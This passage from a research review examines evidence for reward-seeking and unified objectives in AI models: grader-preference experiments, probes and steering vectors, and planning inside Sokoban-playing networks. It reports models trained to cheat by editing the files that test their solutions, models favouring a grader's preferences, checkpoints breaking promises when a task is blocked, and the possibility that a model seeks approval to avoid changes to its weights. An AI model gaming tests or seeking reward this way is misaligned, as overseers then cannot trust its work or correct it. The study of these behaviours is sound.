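A side effect that is equally strong in both copies should largely cancel out when we compare the copies. But nobody has shown that it is equally strong in both, or that it affects the early and late checkpoints in the same way. A useful control would be a third copy fine-tuned on documents that discuss honesty and task completion without attributing a preference to anyone. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated prompts.

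### Whether the documents teach the behaviour directly

If the documents had shown AI models writing list comprehensions, the copies could have imitated them without caring about the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore wrote only about what each party prefers or rewards, and checked every description by hand. Each copy also reads equal amounts of text in favour of both styles, and the copies differ only in which party is said to prefer each style, so simple imitation should affect both about equally.

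Imitation is harder to rule out in the honesty experiment. Those documents describe agents facing a constraint that blocks their task, and specify which response earns a reward. This is close to the test situation, so a model might have learned to associate the situation with the rewarded response. The coding-style results are less vulnerable to this objection because their documents contain no similar story about when to use a quotation mark.

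The documents about different parties could also be unequally persuasive, and the difference could change during training. After more training on code, a model might find it more plausible that a grader checks quotation marks than that company executives do. The grader's documents would then gain influence even if the model had no stronger motive to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that unequal persuasiveness can't explain changes between checkpoints on the grounds that every checkpoint trained on the same documents.

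To look for this, the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate documents for realism on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with no clear advantage for the grader. They consider this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document may not reflect how strongly training on it changes the model's beliefs. They suggest a better check, not yet run, that would set the grader against Python's official style guide, since both are closely associated with code.

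### Models with known targets

To test whether the method detects what a model is trying to please, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one on examples of siding with the grader, one with users and one with OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every gap involving a model's target favoured that target. For the model trained to please the grader, for example, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points in the grader's favour.

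The model trained to please users was less successful on the other three evaluations, where it slightly favoured the grader over users on average. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training moved the gap towards users on all four evaluations. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the method is more trustworthy for detecting a change in a model than for deciding which party the model favours overall.

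The three models are also easy cases, because the researchers had rewritten their reasoning to describe pleasing the target as a goal. A harder test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained independently. Both had learned to cheat at programming tasks by editing the files that test their solutions.

| Model | Average gap before cheating was trained in | Average gap after |
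|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These gaps are for comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the three pairs that include the grader. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that the gpt-oss model adopted cheating more strongly than the Kimi model, which is consistent with the size of the changes.

This is some of the best evidence that the method measures more than a narrow habit. If the gpt-oss model had only learned to edit test files, we would not expect it to start using list comprehensions because a grader rewards them, and the documents never mentioned editing tests. Training in one way of earning reward apparently made the model more responsive to a different one.

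### How far this supports a unified objective

If the late o3 checkpoint only had fixed responses to the task, such as a habit of breaking promises when the task is blocked, both copies should have broken promises at similar rates, because they faced the same supervisor, tool and program. Suppose a gap as large as 78 points has a probability of 0.6 if the model pursues the grader's approval, and 0.05 if it has only fixed responses but the documents may have had side effects. The result then favours pursuit of approval by 12 to 1.

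The result also counts against one explanation for Zhou and Ackerman's null result, at least for these checkpoints. A model whose single objective was to do what users want shouldn't follow a grader's preference for a coding style it believes users dislike.

A more flexible heuristic could still explain much of the behaviour. The documents state which action the grader rewards, so a model needs only to recall that action and perform it. A harder test would use documents that describe what the grader measures without naming an action that scores well. For example, the model might learn that the grader rewards programs that use little memory, while users prefer programs that are easy to read. Recall of a recommended action would be a much weaker explanation if the model then found unfamiliar ways to save memory that made its programs harder to read, and favoured readability over memory savings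 when the preferences were swapped.

A model that passed this harder test might still seek reward only in some contexts. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. They suggest that a model could reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary conversation rely on habits of satisfying users. A large gap in coding tasks is about as probable under context-weighted goals as under a unified objective, so it hardly distinguishes the two.

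The variation between the 14 coding evaluations doesn't settle this either. The grader may matter less to the model in some tasks, or the model may fail to recall the documents in those tasks. A tester could use a preference that applies to many kinds of work, such as one for short or long paragraphs, and measure the gap in coding, conversation and translation. Comparing tasks in which the model recalls the documents equally often would help separate a change in its goals from a failure of memory.

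The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights so that it can pursue another objective later. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes both, and both would produce the same gap. In the second case, the experiment didn't measure the model's unified objective, if it has one.

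A version closer to outcome devaluation might separate these motives. Documents could describe a grader that still scores every response, but whose scores no longer affect training, deployment or anything else. A model that wants approval for its own sake should keep following the grader's preferences, while one that wants approval only for its consequences should stop. The tester would have to confirm that the model believed the scores had no consequences, since a model that doubted this would still have reason to please the grader.

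## What it shows when a goal can be read from a network's activations

A model's activations might reveal motives that its behaviour does not reveal. If a model ranks outcomes, some of its activations probably represent how good each outcome is. Researchers have used probes to look for such representations.

### Training and scoring a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether the maze agent's activations carry the position of the door. We run the agent in 5,000 mazes, record the activations h from one layer, and label each record by whether the door is on the left or right. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and predicts "left" if the result is positive. We adjust w and b to fit 4,000 of the records, leaving the agent unchanged, and score the probe on the other 1,000. If the property is a number,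 the usual score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

A probe's high score may only show that the probe is good at learning. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorize. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has exploited irrelevant features.

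Even a selective probe may find information that the network doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that a probe can learn to predict a property irrelevant to the network's own task.

### Four results of increasing strength

| Result | What it makes unlikely | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the goal | The network discards the information | All three hypotheses |
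| The probe beats one trained on the raw input | The network merely passes its input along | All three hypotheses |
| Editing the representation changes behaviour as predicted | The network ignores the information | All three hypotheses |
| The same representation governs behaviour in many contexts | Heuristics with nothing in common | A unified objective, context-weighted goals, or heuristics that feed a shared signal |

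A probe might find the door in the activations of an agent that ignores doors, because the door is visible in the picture of the maze. To check for this, the probe can be compared with one trained on the picture itself. Probes on an agent for the survival game Craftax only matched such a baseline. If the probe on the activations does better, the network has computed something from the picture, such as the direction of the shortest route. But well-tuned heuristics also need processed cues, so this result doesn't rule them out.

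Editing the activations shows whether the network uses the information. Mini and colleagues often redirected the mouse by editing the cheese-tracking channels, but the same edits would also redirect a mouse with a habit of approaching cheese. If one edit works equally well in many contexts, separate habits become a less likely explanation. Even then, the network might not rank the options consistently across mazes, because the same activations could mark whichever option ranked highest in each maze.

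### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They prompted the model with a grid made of text symbols and instructed it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible.

The researchers first reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep the shortest route the same length, and none significantly affected the model's success or accuracy. This is evidence against the model relying on crude habits, such as a preference for moving right. It isn't evidence that the model learned a goal in training, because the prompt supplied the goal.

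To decode the model's map of the grid, the researchers trained a probe to predict what was in a square from the model's activations and the square's coordinates. A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70 per cent of squares. On 11-by-11 grids, it was right for 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred, with several squares around the goal labelled as the goal. But the probe's best single guess was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on 15-by-15 grids.

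The probe's hidden layer calls for some caution, because Hewitt and Liang found that probes with hidden layers had low selectivity. The prompt also lists every square exactly, so a probe on the raw text could in principle be perfect. The maps show that the model retains some information about where the goal is, but not that it has worked out anything new.

On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues infer that many mistakes come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But slightly more of the moves, about 87 per cent, were optimal on the real grid. The model evidently had information that the probe missed, because moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid in 61 to 87 per cent of cases, depending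 on the grid's size.

They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since routes often repeat the same move. Experiments on agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing game, test decoded plans more rigorously.

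Finally, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position and a different move was best. This never changed the model's move in 456 attempts when they did it in a single layer, but always did when they did it in every layer at once. Replacing activations in every layer, however, comes close to showing the model the other grid or copying its finished decision. Although a probe can decode the goal's position, the experiment didn't find a single layer whose representation of that position controls the moves.

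### Whether the useless key reveals a heuristic

In some grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door. The agent picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always override this association. If so, a learned heuristic still influenced the agent's moves when it had an assigned goal.

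The figures are weaker evidence of this than they look. In the grids without a door, 97.2 per cent of moves were optimal, so the 75 per cent covers only rare mistakes, some of which would go towards the key by chance. Where the route with the key was as short as the other, an agent pursuing only the goal had no reason to avoid it. The success rate there was 71.4 per cent with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, chance could easily produce that difference.

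The results could also come from the prompt, which describes what keys do and, under the heading "Important", tells the agent to pick up the key before opening a door. A model whose only objective was to follow the prompt might sometimes misapply this instruction. If the results have a probability of 0.5 under a learned attraction to keys and 0.3 under a misapplied instruction, they favour the attraction by less than 2 to 1. A prompt stating that the grid has no doors and the key is useless would distinguish the two explanations much better.

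### How a network with several targets picks one

Editing worked better on the network trained to collect three keys and a gem. In a maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, the network took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. After experimenters added a constant to one layer's activations, it took the green key first 94 per cent of the time and could still navigate.

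The experimenters traced this to something like a map of places still to visit. Activations were strongly negative in parts of the maze the agent hadn't yet visited, and they jumped towards zero as it collected each object. Over one episode, the average in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a constant to the layer's activations makes them resemble those from later in the game, when the green key comes next. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant made the agent more likely to go for the red key.

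In a second edit, the experimenters kept activations within their normal range by setting those for chosen arms of a maze to zero. The agent then reliably avoided those arms, whichever objects were in them. Probes suggest that the network picks a target before it picks a direction. They identified the current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy in a middle layer. Later layers lost this information, while the direction of the next move became somewhat easier to decode.

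A single mechanism that serves every target is unlike a set of unrelated reflexes. But the mechanism marks where to go, and the network could choose that target either by habit or by comparing outcomes. If the agent's goal is the gem, taking the blue key when no lock blocks the gem looks like a habit. The same behavior would also fit an objective that values the keys themselves.

### Classifying a whole network as goal-directed

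Some researchers have tried to detect goal-directedness without first specifying a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define it as a likelihood ratio:

G(π) = P(π | near-optimal for a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random).

They estimate G by training a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy coming from the first source, G for that policy is p / (1 − p). Another version compares policies trained on sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, with policies trained on dense rewards, which every state provides. The idea is that sparse rewards require an agent to look further ahead.

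As an analogy for language models, they fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, correcting either one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text or every token. A classifier trained on these copies' activations could then tell which copies fine-tuned on other maths problems had received sparser corrections. Its accuracy was above 70 per cent for the densely trained copies. This shows that a classifier can detect how a model was trained, but not whether sparse training produces goals, which is the question at issue.

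Xu and Rivera's test with a simulated taxi shows how such a classifier can go wrong, although theirs was given policies rather than activations. They altered 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its behaviour was no longer optimal for any consistent set of values. The classifier's ratings stayed about the same, which they count as evidence against their method.

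An early attempt to isolate an agent's objective looked at weights rather than activations. The experimenter trained an agent on one reward, then on another, and hoped the change in its weights would reveal the change in its objective. One problem was that further training can also change the policy directly. The method works only if the agent derives its moves from a separately stored objective, which is close to assuming that it has a unified objective.

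### A direction that predicts and controls choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a better candidate for a general representation of value. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations at the end of the request. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, which they call the preference vector.

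On new tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of a probe's training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate model's encoding of the task text did worse, especially on left-out topics. Comparing against that probe is close to comparing against the raw input, although the encoding may itself contain some evaluation.

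The researchers then added the vector to Gemma's activations over the text of one task and subtracted it over the other. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest edit against it to 0.99 with the strongest edit in its favour. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

### One scale with different rankings

Gilg and colleagues also told Gemma to play personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil man who enjoys cruelty. They had found the vector without any persona prompt, but the same edits moved choices from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average across six personas. The edits could even make the evil persona choose benign tasks, so the vector doesn't just strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

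The vector's scores also changed with the persona. By default, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones, but under the evil persona they scored 1.15 points higher. Scores from the text encoding did not reverse. The vector's scores reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations after a response to the task. In other cases, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

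A probe trained on the default assistant's choices also predicted the evil persona's utilities, with a correlation of 0.24. That is weak, but the assistant's and the persona's utilities correlated at −0.15, so the probe wasn't just tracking the assistant's preferences.

One direction in Gemma's activations predicts and controls choices across many topics and personas. Suppose such broad control has a probability of 0.5 if the model compares options on a common scale, and 0.1 if unrelated responses settle each kind of choice. The result then favours a common scale by 5 to 1. But a unified objective requires one ranking, and the ranking on this scale changes with the persona. Context-weighted goals could explain that pattern, as could a single objective of playing whatever character the prompt describes. The second possibility also made the writing experiments hard to interpret.

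Gilg and colleagues looked for a fixed set of preferences underlying the personas. If the assistant's preferences underlay every persona, the predictions of a probe trained on one persona and applied to another should be pulled towards the assistant's preferences. But in 28 of 30 cases, the predictions were closer to the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on.

Transfer was less reliable when fine-tuning created the persona. Probes transferred between the ordinary Qwen and a copy fine-tuned to be sadistic made predictions that correlated with the actual utilities at only −0.10 and 0.05. Transfer did work for eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned into Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

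### Decoding without control

The Qwen probe predicted choices better than Gemma's, but editing along its direction hardly changed them. The largest shift in probability at the standard strength was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, though this pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar gap within one model, Llama-3.1-8B, when it received conflicting instructions. With edits along the direction that best separated its responses, the model followed the system instruction only 15.6% of the time. Editing along another direction raised the rate from 13.2% to 53.0%.

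Deleting a direction can also mislead. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same. Gemma may still need the information, because deleting one direction can leave another copy intact, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. If a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. In Jiang's experiments on models that track brackets and other sequences, new probes recovered the original accuracy after such deletions. When Jiang instead kept deleting directions until linear probes did no better than chance, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3 per cent.

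Gemma's activations also contain other directions that predict its preferences, but they are less general. After Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector, new probes predicted utilities almost as well on topics they were trained on, but far worse on held-out topics. The signal that generalized across topics was therefore mostly in the removed direction, yet removing it barely changed Gemma's choices. Separate valuations for each topic may be enough to produce those choices, which would count against a unified objective.

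This is only a hint, because a linear deletion can leave a non-linear signal behind, and later layers may rebuild what was deleted from an earlier one. A stronger test would delete every direction that predicts choices between coding tasks, then check whether the model still made its usual choices between pieces of fiction, for example. If it did, but no longer made its usual choices between coding tasks, the model would probably be valuing the two kinds of task separately.

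## Planning inside agents trained without a model of their environment

A network that represents a goal might use it to compare possible routes before moving. Planning in this way involves more than responding to cues, so evidence of it counts against the simplest kind of heuristics. The most detailed evidence comes from agents that play Sokoban.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. In the version most researchers use, the playable area is 8 by 8 squares and holds four boxes and four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for every move.

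Some game-playing programs, such as MuZero, learn a model that predicts what will follow from each move, then use it in a search algorithm that programmers wrote. *Model-free* training, which produced the CoinRun and maze agents, only makes rewarded moves more likely, without supplying a model or a search algorithm. If a network trained this way plans, it learned to do so because planning earned reward.

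Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each layer's activations form a grid that matches the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. The network carries these activations from one move to the next as memory. The version that later studies examined most closely has three layers and runs all three in sequence three times before each move. Each run through the layers is called a tick.

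### Why extra thinking time did not settle the question

The DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for the best network with built-in planning that Guez and colleagues tested. It did almost as well on levels with seven boxes, though it had trained only on levels with four.

Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The networks received no new information during these steps but could keep computing. DRC networks solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler network with memory did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones.

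A planner should benefit from more time, but so might a network of heuristics. Much of the information in a DRC spreads from each square to its neighbours, so a heuristic that depends on a distant target may need several ticks to take effect. If the benefit has a probability of 0.9 under planning and 0.5 under such heuristics, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8. Guez and colleagues describe their approach as behaviourist and treat planning as a property of what an agent does, whatever happens inside it, so they weren't trying to rule out these heuristics.

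### Decoding where the boxes will go

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network's internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

They guessed that a Sokoban planner would keep track of two things for every square:

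- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers ran the trained agent through 3,000 levels and labelled every square by what the agent went on to do. They then trained linear probes to predict each square's label from one layer's 32 activations for that square.

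Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting that label. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is usually right when it assigns that label. In the middle layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions a box might move. Baseline probes given only the contents of the same square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

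That baseline is very weak, because the contents of one square are almost useless for predicting where a box will go. When both kinds of probe were given a 3-by-3 patch, the baseline rose to about 0.4 and the probes on the activations stayed at about 0.93. Even then, the baseline had no information about most of the board. The comparison shows that the network has gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored its prediction about a square at that square.

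The predictions form a map of arrows. Probes trained to read the agent's move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than their baseline, even with access to all of a layer's activations, so the network apparently doesn't store its plan as a list of moves such as "left, left, up".

### Watching the plan develop

Bush and colleagues next held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded the map after each tick. On average over 1,000 levels, the map predicted what the agent later did steadily better. This suggests that thinking time helps because the plan improves while the agent waits.

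They also designed levels in which the obvious first push is a mistake. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long. In the examples they show, the decoded path grew backward from the far end of the corridor, and the agent changed its first push once the path reached the entrance.

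In other levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. The agent sometimes dropped a route that couldn't work or reassigned a box when two were heading for the same target. When the researchers built a wall across a planned route, the agent found another way round. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent used it in three of the five levels shown and ignored it in the other two.

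These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent behaves like this. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents the same research question and a trained Sokoban agent, but not the original findings. On average, the group recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. It did best on the probing results and missed the bidirectional search. This is a partial check at most, because Chung worked on both studies and the agents' language models may have been trained on the original paper.

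### Editing the plan

A decoded map could be a by-product that doesn't influence the agent's moves. Bush and colleagues tested this by editing the map. Each probe has a set of weights for each label, and adding the weights for "never" to a square's activations should make the network represent that square as one it won't use.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. They marked the squares of the short route "never" and put one arrow at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of a similar size.

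| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the agent's path are harder to interpret than those to the box's route, although they look more impressive. Random edits worked about 30 per cent of the time on average, and their success varied enormously between sets of random weights. With only two paths available, anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent down the other. Consistent with this, leaving out the "never" marks reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

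The clearest result is therefore for box routes in the third layer, where the probe's edits succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and random edits almost never did. The researchers supplied only the first arrow of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.7 if the network builds routes and acts on them, and 0.05 if cues trigger each push separately. The likelihood ratio is then 14 to 1 in favour of route-building.

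Edits could also improve the agent's play. Without extra thinking time, the agent solved none of 200 further levels with a corridor that it could block. It solved many of them when given time to think, and also when the researchers added an arrow leading into the corridor. Damage to the network is a poor explanation for solving a level that the agent otherwise fails, though it could explain why an agent takes a worse route.

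### Path channels and extension kernels

Bush and colleagues showed that the network has a plan, but not how its weights produce one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in another DRC network trained on Sokoban.

The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, store future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes that will happen on the same square at different times.

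When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory in the path channels at every step, the network solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. Erasing it in the other 37 channels reduced the number solved by 10.5 per cent, while erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. Editing path channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along a probe's direction. For channels that store the agent's own movements, channel edits succeeded 53 per cent of the time and probe edits 21 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

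The network builds plans with *kernels*, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square to combine values from the squares nearby. The process has four parts:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start short pieces of path next to them.
2. *Plan extension kernels* lengthen each piece by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so the network prefers to continue straight.
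3. Walls produce negative values. The extension kernels spread these back along the path and erase a route that has hit an obstacle.
4. Where two routes start from the same square, each reduces the other's value until only the stronger remains.

The researchers tested the third part by changing negative values to positive ones in 512 levels, at moments when a route was about to fade. This kept the route from fading 85 per cent of the time in the channels for later moves, but only 49 per cent of the time in the channels for the next few moves, perhaps because negative values there have other uses.

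Their account also let them improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded before they connected. They multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for that level got stuck in a loop. Four networks trained from other random seeds had the same kinds of channels and kernels.

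The account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the route it chooses for no good reason.

### A worked example

Consider this 5-by-5 board, with the agent standing just to the left of the box.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | | |
| **2** | agent | box | | wall | |
| **3** | | | wall | wall | |
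| **4** | | | | target | |
| **5** | | | | | |

The easiest move is to push the box right to c2, but walls to the right of and below that square would trap the box there permanently. The only solution is to push the box down twice, to b4, and then right twice.

The next table shows a simplified version of the mechanism, with invented values. "Right at b2" is the value for pushing a box right from b2.

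| Update | Right at b2 | Right at c2 | Down at b2 | Down at b3 | Right at b4 | Right at c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first update, the box starts two pieces of path at b2, one going right and one going down. The target starts another at c4, because pushing the box right from there would finish the level. The wall at d2 contributes −2 to the "right" channel.

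In the second update, each piece grows by one square. The rightward path reaches c2 with a value of 1, but the wall's −2 also spreads there, making the total −1. The downward path reaches b3, and the path from the target reaches back to b4. These two paths join because a push down from b3 puts the box on b4.

In the third update, the −1 at c2 spreads back to b2 and cancels the path to the right. "Down" is now the strongest option at b2, so the agent walks round to b1 and starts pushing the box down.

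A habit of never pushing boxes into corners would also avoid the trap, but it would not determine the other three pushes. The mechanism finds the whole route and would find a different one if the walls were elsewhere.

### What planning implies about objectives

These results are strong evidence that a DRC network does not play Sokoban by cue and response alone. They also fit Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied environments favour search, since Sokoban levels rarely share a solution.

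Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs from the training reward. Training penalized the agent for every move, but the values in the path channels don't reflect the length of a route. The network still usually picks the shorter route, because the pieces of a shorter path meet sooner.

Researchers loaded two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. A planner that compared the routes' total lengths would have chosen the shorter one both times. The experiment shows that a preference we might infer from the agent's behaviour, such as "shorter routes are better", may not exist anywhere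 in the network as a ranking of outcomes. The network would never reach this state in normal play, so the result doesn't show that the agent lacks a consistent preference there.

Calling the network a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if the term only requires a search for routes that meet some criterion. A unified objective requires more than such a search, and the evidence for planning does not settle three questions about whether the network has one.

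The network may not represent its goal separately from its planning. In every training level, the boxes belonged on the targets, so nothing in training favored storing the goal separately. The goal may consist only of the kernels that start paths at targets. In that case, the network would have a procedure for connecting boxes to targets, but no component that represents this outcome as better than another.

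It may not be possible to change the agent's goal. Bush and colleagues changed the route the agent took, but the boxes still went to the targets.

We also don't know whether an agent pursues the same goal in other contexts. Bush and colleagues found early signs of planning in a network without memory that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC network that plays a version of Pac-Man. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) decoded an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps ahead in a foraging game, though an agent that regularly returned to one place would also be predictable. These results suggest that planning may be common, but they come from different networks, each trained on one game, so they can't show that one network ranks outcomes the same way in two settings.

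One of Bush and colleagues' observations suggests how planning and heuristics could coexist. They gave the network levels that contained boxes and targets but no agent. The network still planned routes, and in some levels it later dropped them. They take this as evidence that the network searches for routes with the goal of connecting boxes and targets, but we would equally expect this result if boxes and targets trigger a planning routine. A model could have many such routines, each an effective planner in its own setting, with nothing to rank their goals against each other. Planning in Sokoban is therefore about as probable under context-weighted goals as under a unified objective (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

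An agent can also serve one objective without planning. A maze agent could store a number for every square, higher for squares nearer the exit, and always step to the neighbouring square with the highest number. A single ranking would guide all its moves, but the agent would never consider a sequence of actions. A lack of planning is therefore weak evidence against a unified objective, particularly in a small world where stored values are enough. Likewise, evidence that a chess network looks ahead doesn't settle whether it has one objective.

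### The retargeting experiment that is missing

To find out whether the planner's goal is separate and changeable, researchers would have to retarget the same planner towards a different goal. No published experiment on a Sokoban network appears to have done this.

Taufeeque and colleagues identified eight channels that mostly mark the positions of targets. The most obvious edit, writing a false target into these channels, might well send a box to an empty square. But it would only change where the network represents a target, as Mini and colleagues changed where the maze mouse represented the cheese. This would not show whether the network's goal is built into its planner, because a network built that way would respond to the edit in the same way.

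A better test would add blue tiles to the levels and give no reward for putting boxes on them. The tester would look for an edit that makes the network push boxes to blue tiles and leave the ordinary targets empty. Probes would be used to confirm that the network still registers both kinds of square correctly. The edit shouldn't supply any part of the route, and it should work in levels the tester didn't use to find it, including levels with detours and traps. Random edits of the same size should fail.

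Training the network from the start to switch between targets and blue tiles on a signal would make success more likely. But the result would then show what that special training produces, not whether ordinary training produces a separate goal that can be edited, which is the question here.

To test whether a network pursues the same goal in different contexts, the tester could train it on two games that use the same objects, such as Sokoban and a game in which the agent collects tiles by walking over them. The tester could then try an edit found in Sokoban in the second game.

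| How the network stores its end | Effect of the edit in Sokoban | Effect in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking shared by both games | Plans routes to blue tiles | Collects blue tiles first |
| A separate end for each game | Plans routes to blue tiles | No change |
| An end built into each planner | No edit redirects the planner cleanly | No change |

The first row would be strong evidence for a shared ranking, because one edit would have changed two kinds of behaviour that require different moves. The last row is harder to establish, because an edit can fail either when the network has no separate goal or when the tester looked in the wrong place. The same ambiguity affects a failed attempt to retarget an agent in Craftax. A tester could reduce it by first running the same search on a network built with a separate, known goal input. If the tester found that input but found nothing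 in the ordinary network, the failure would be better evidence that the goal is part of the planner.

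## Look-ahead and overriding habits in a chess network

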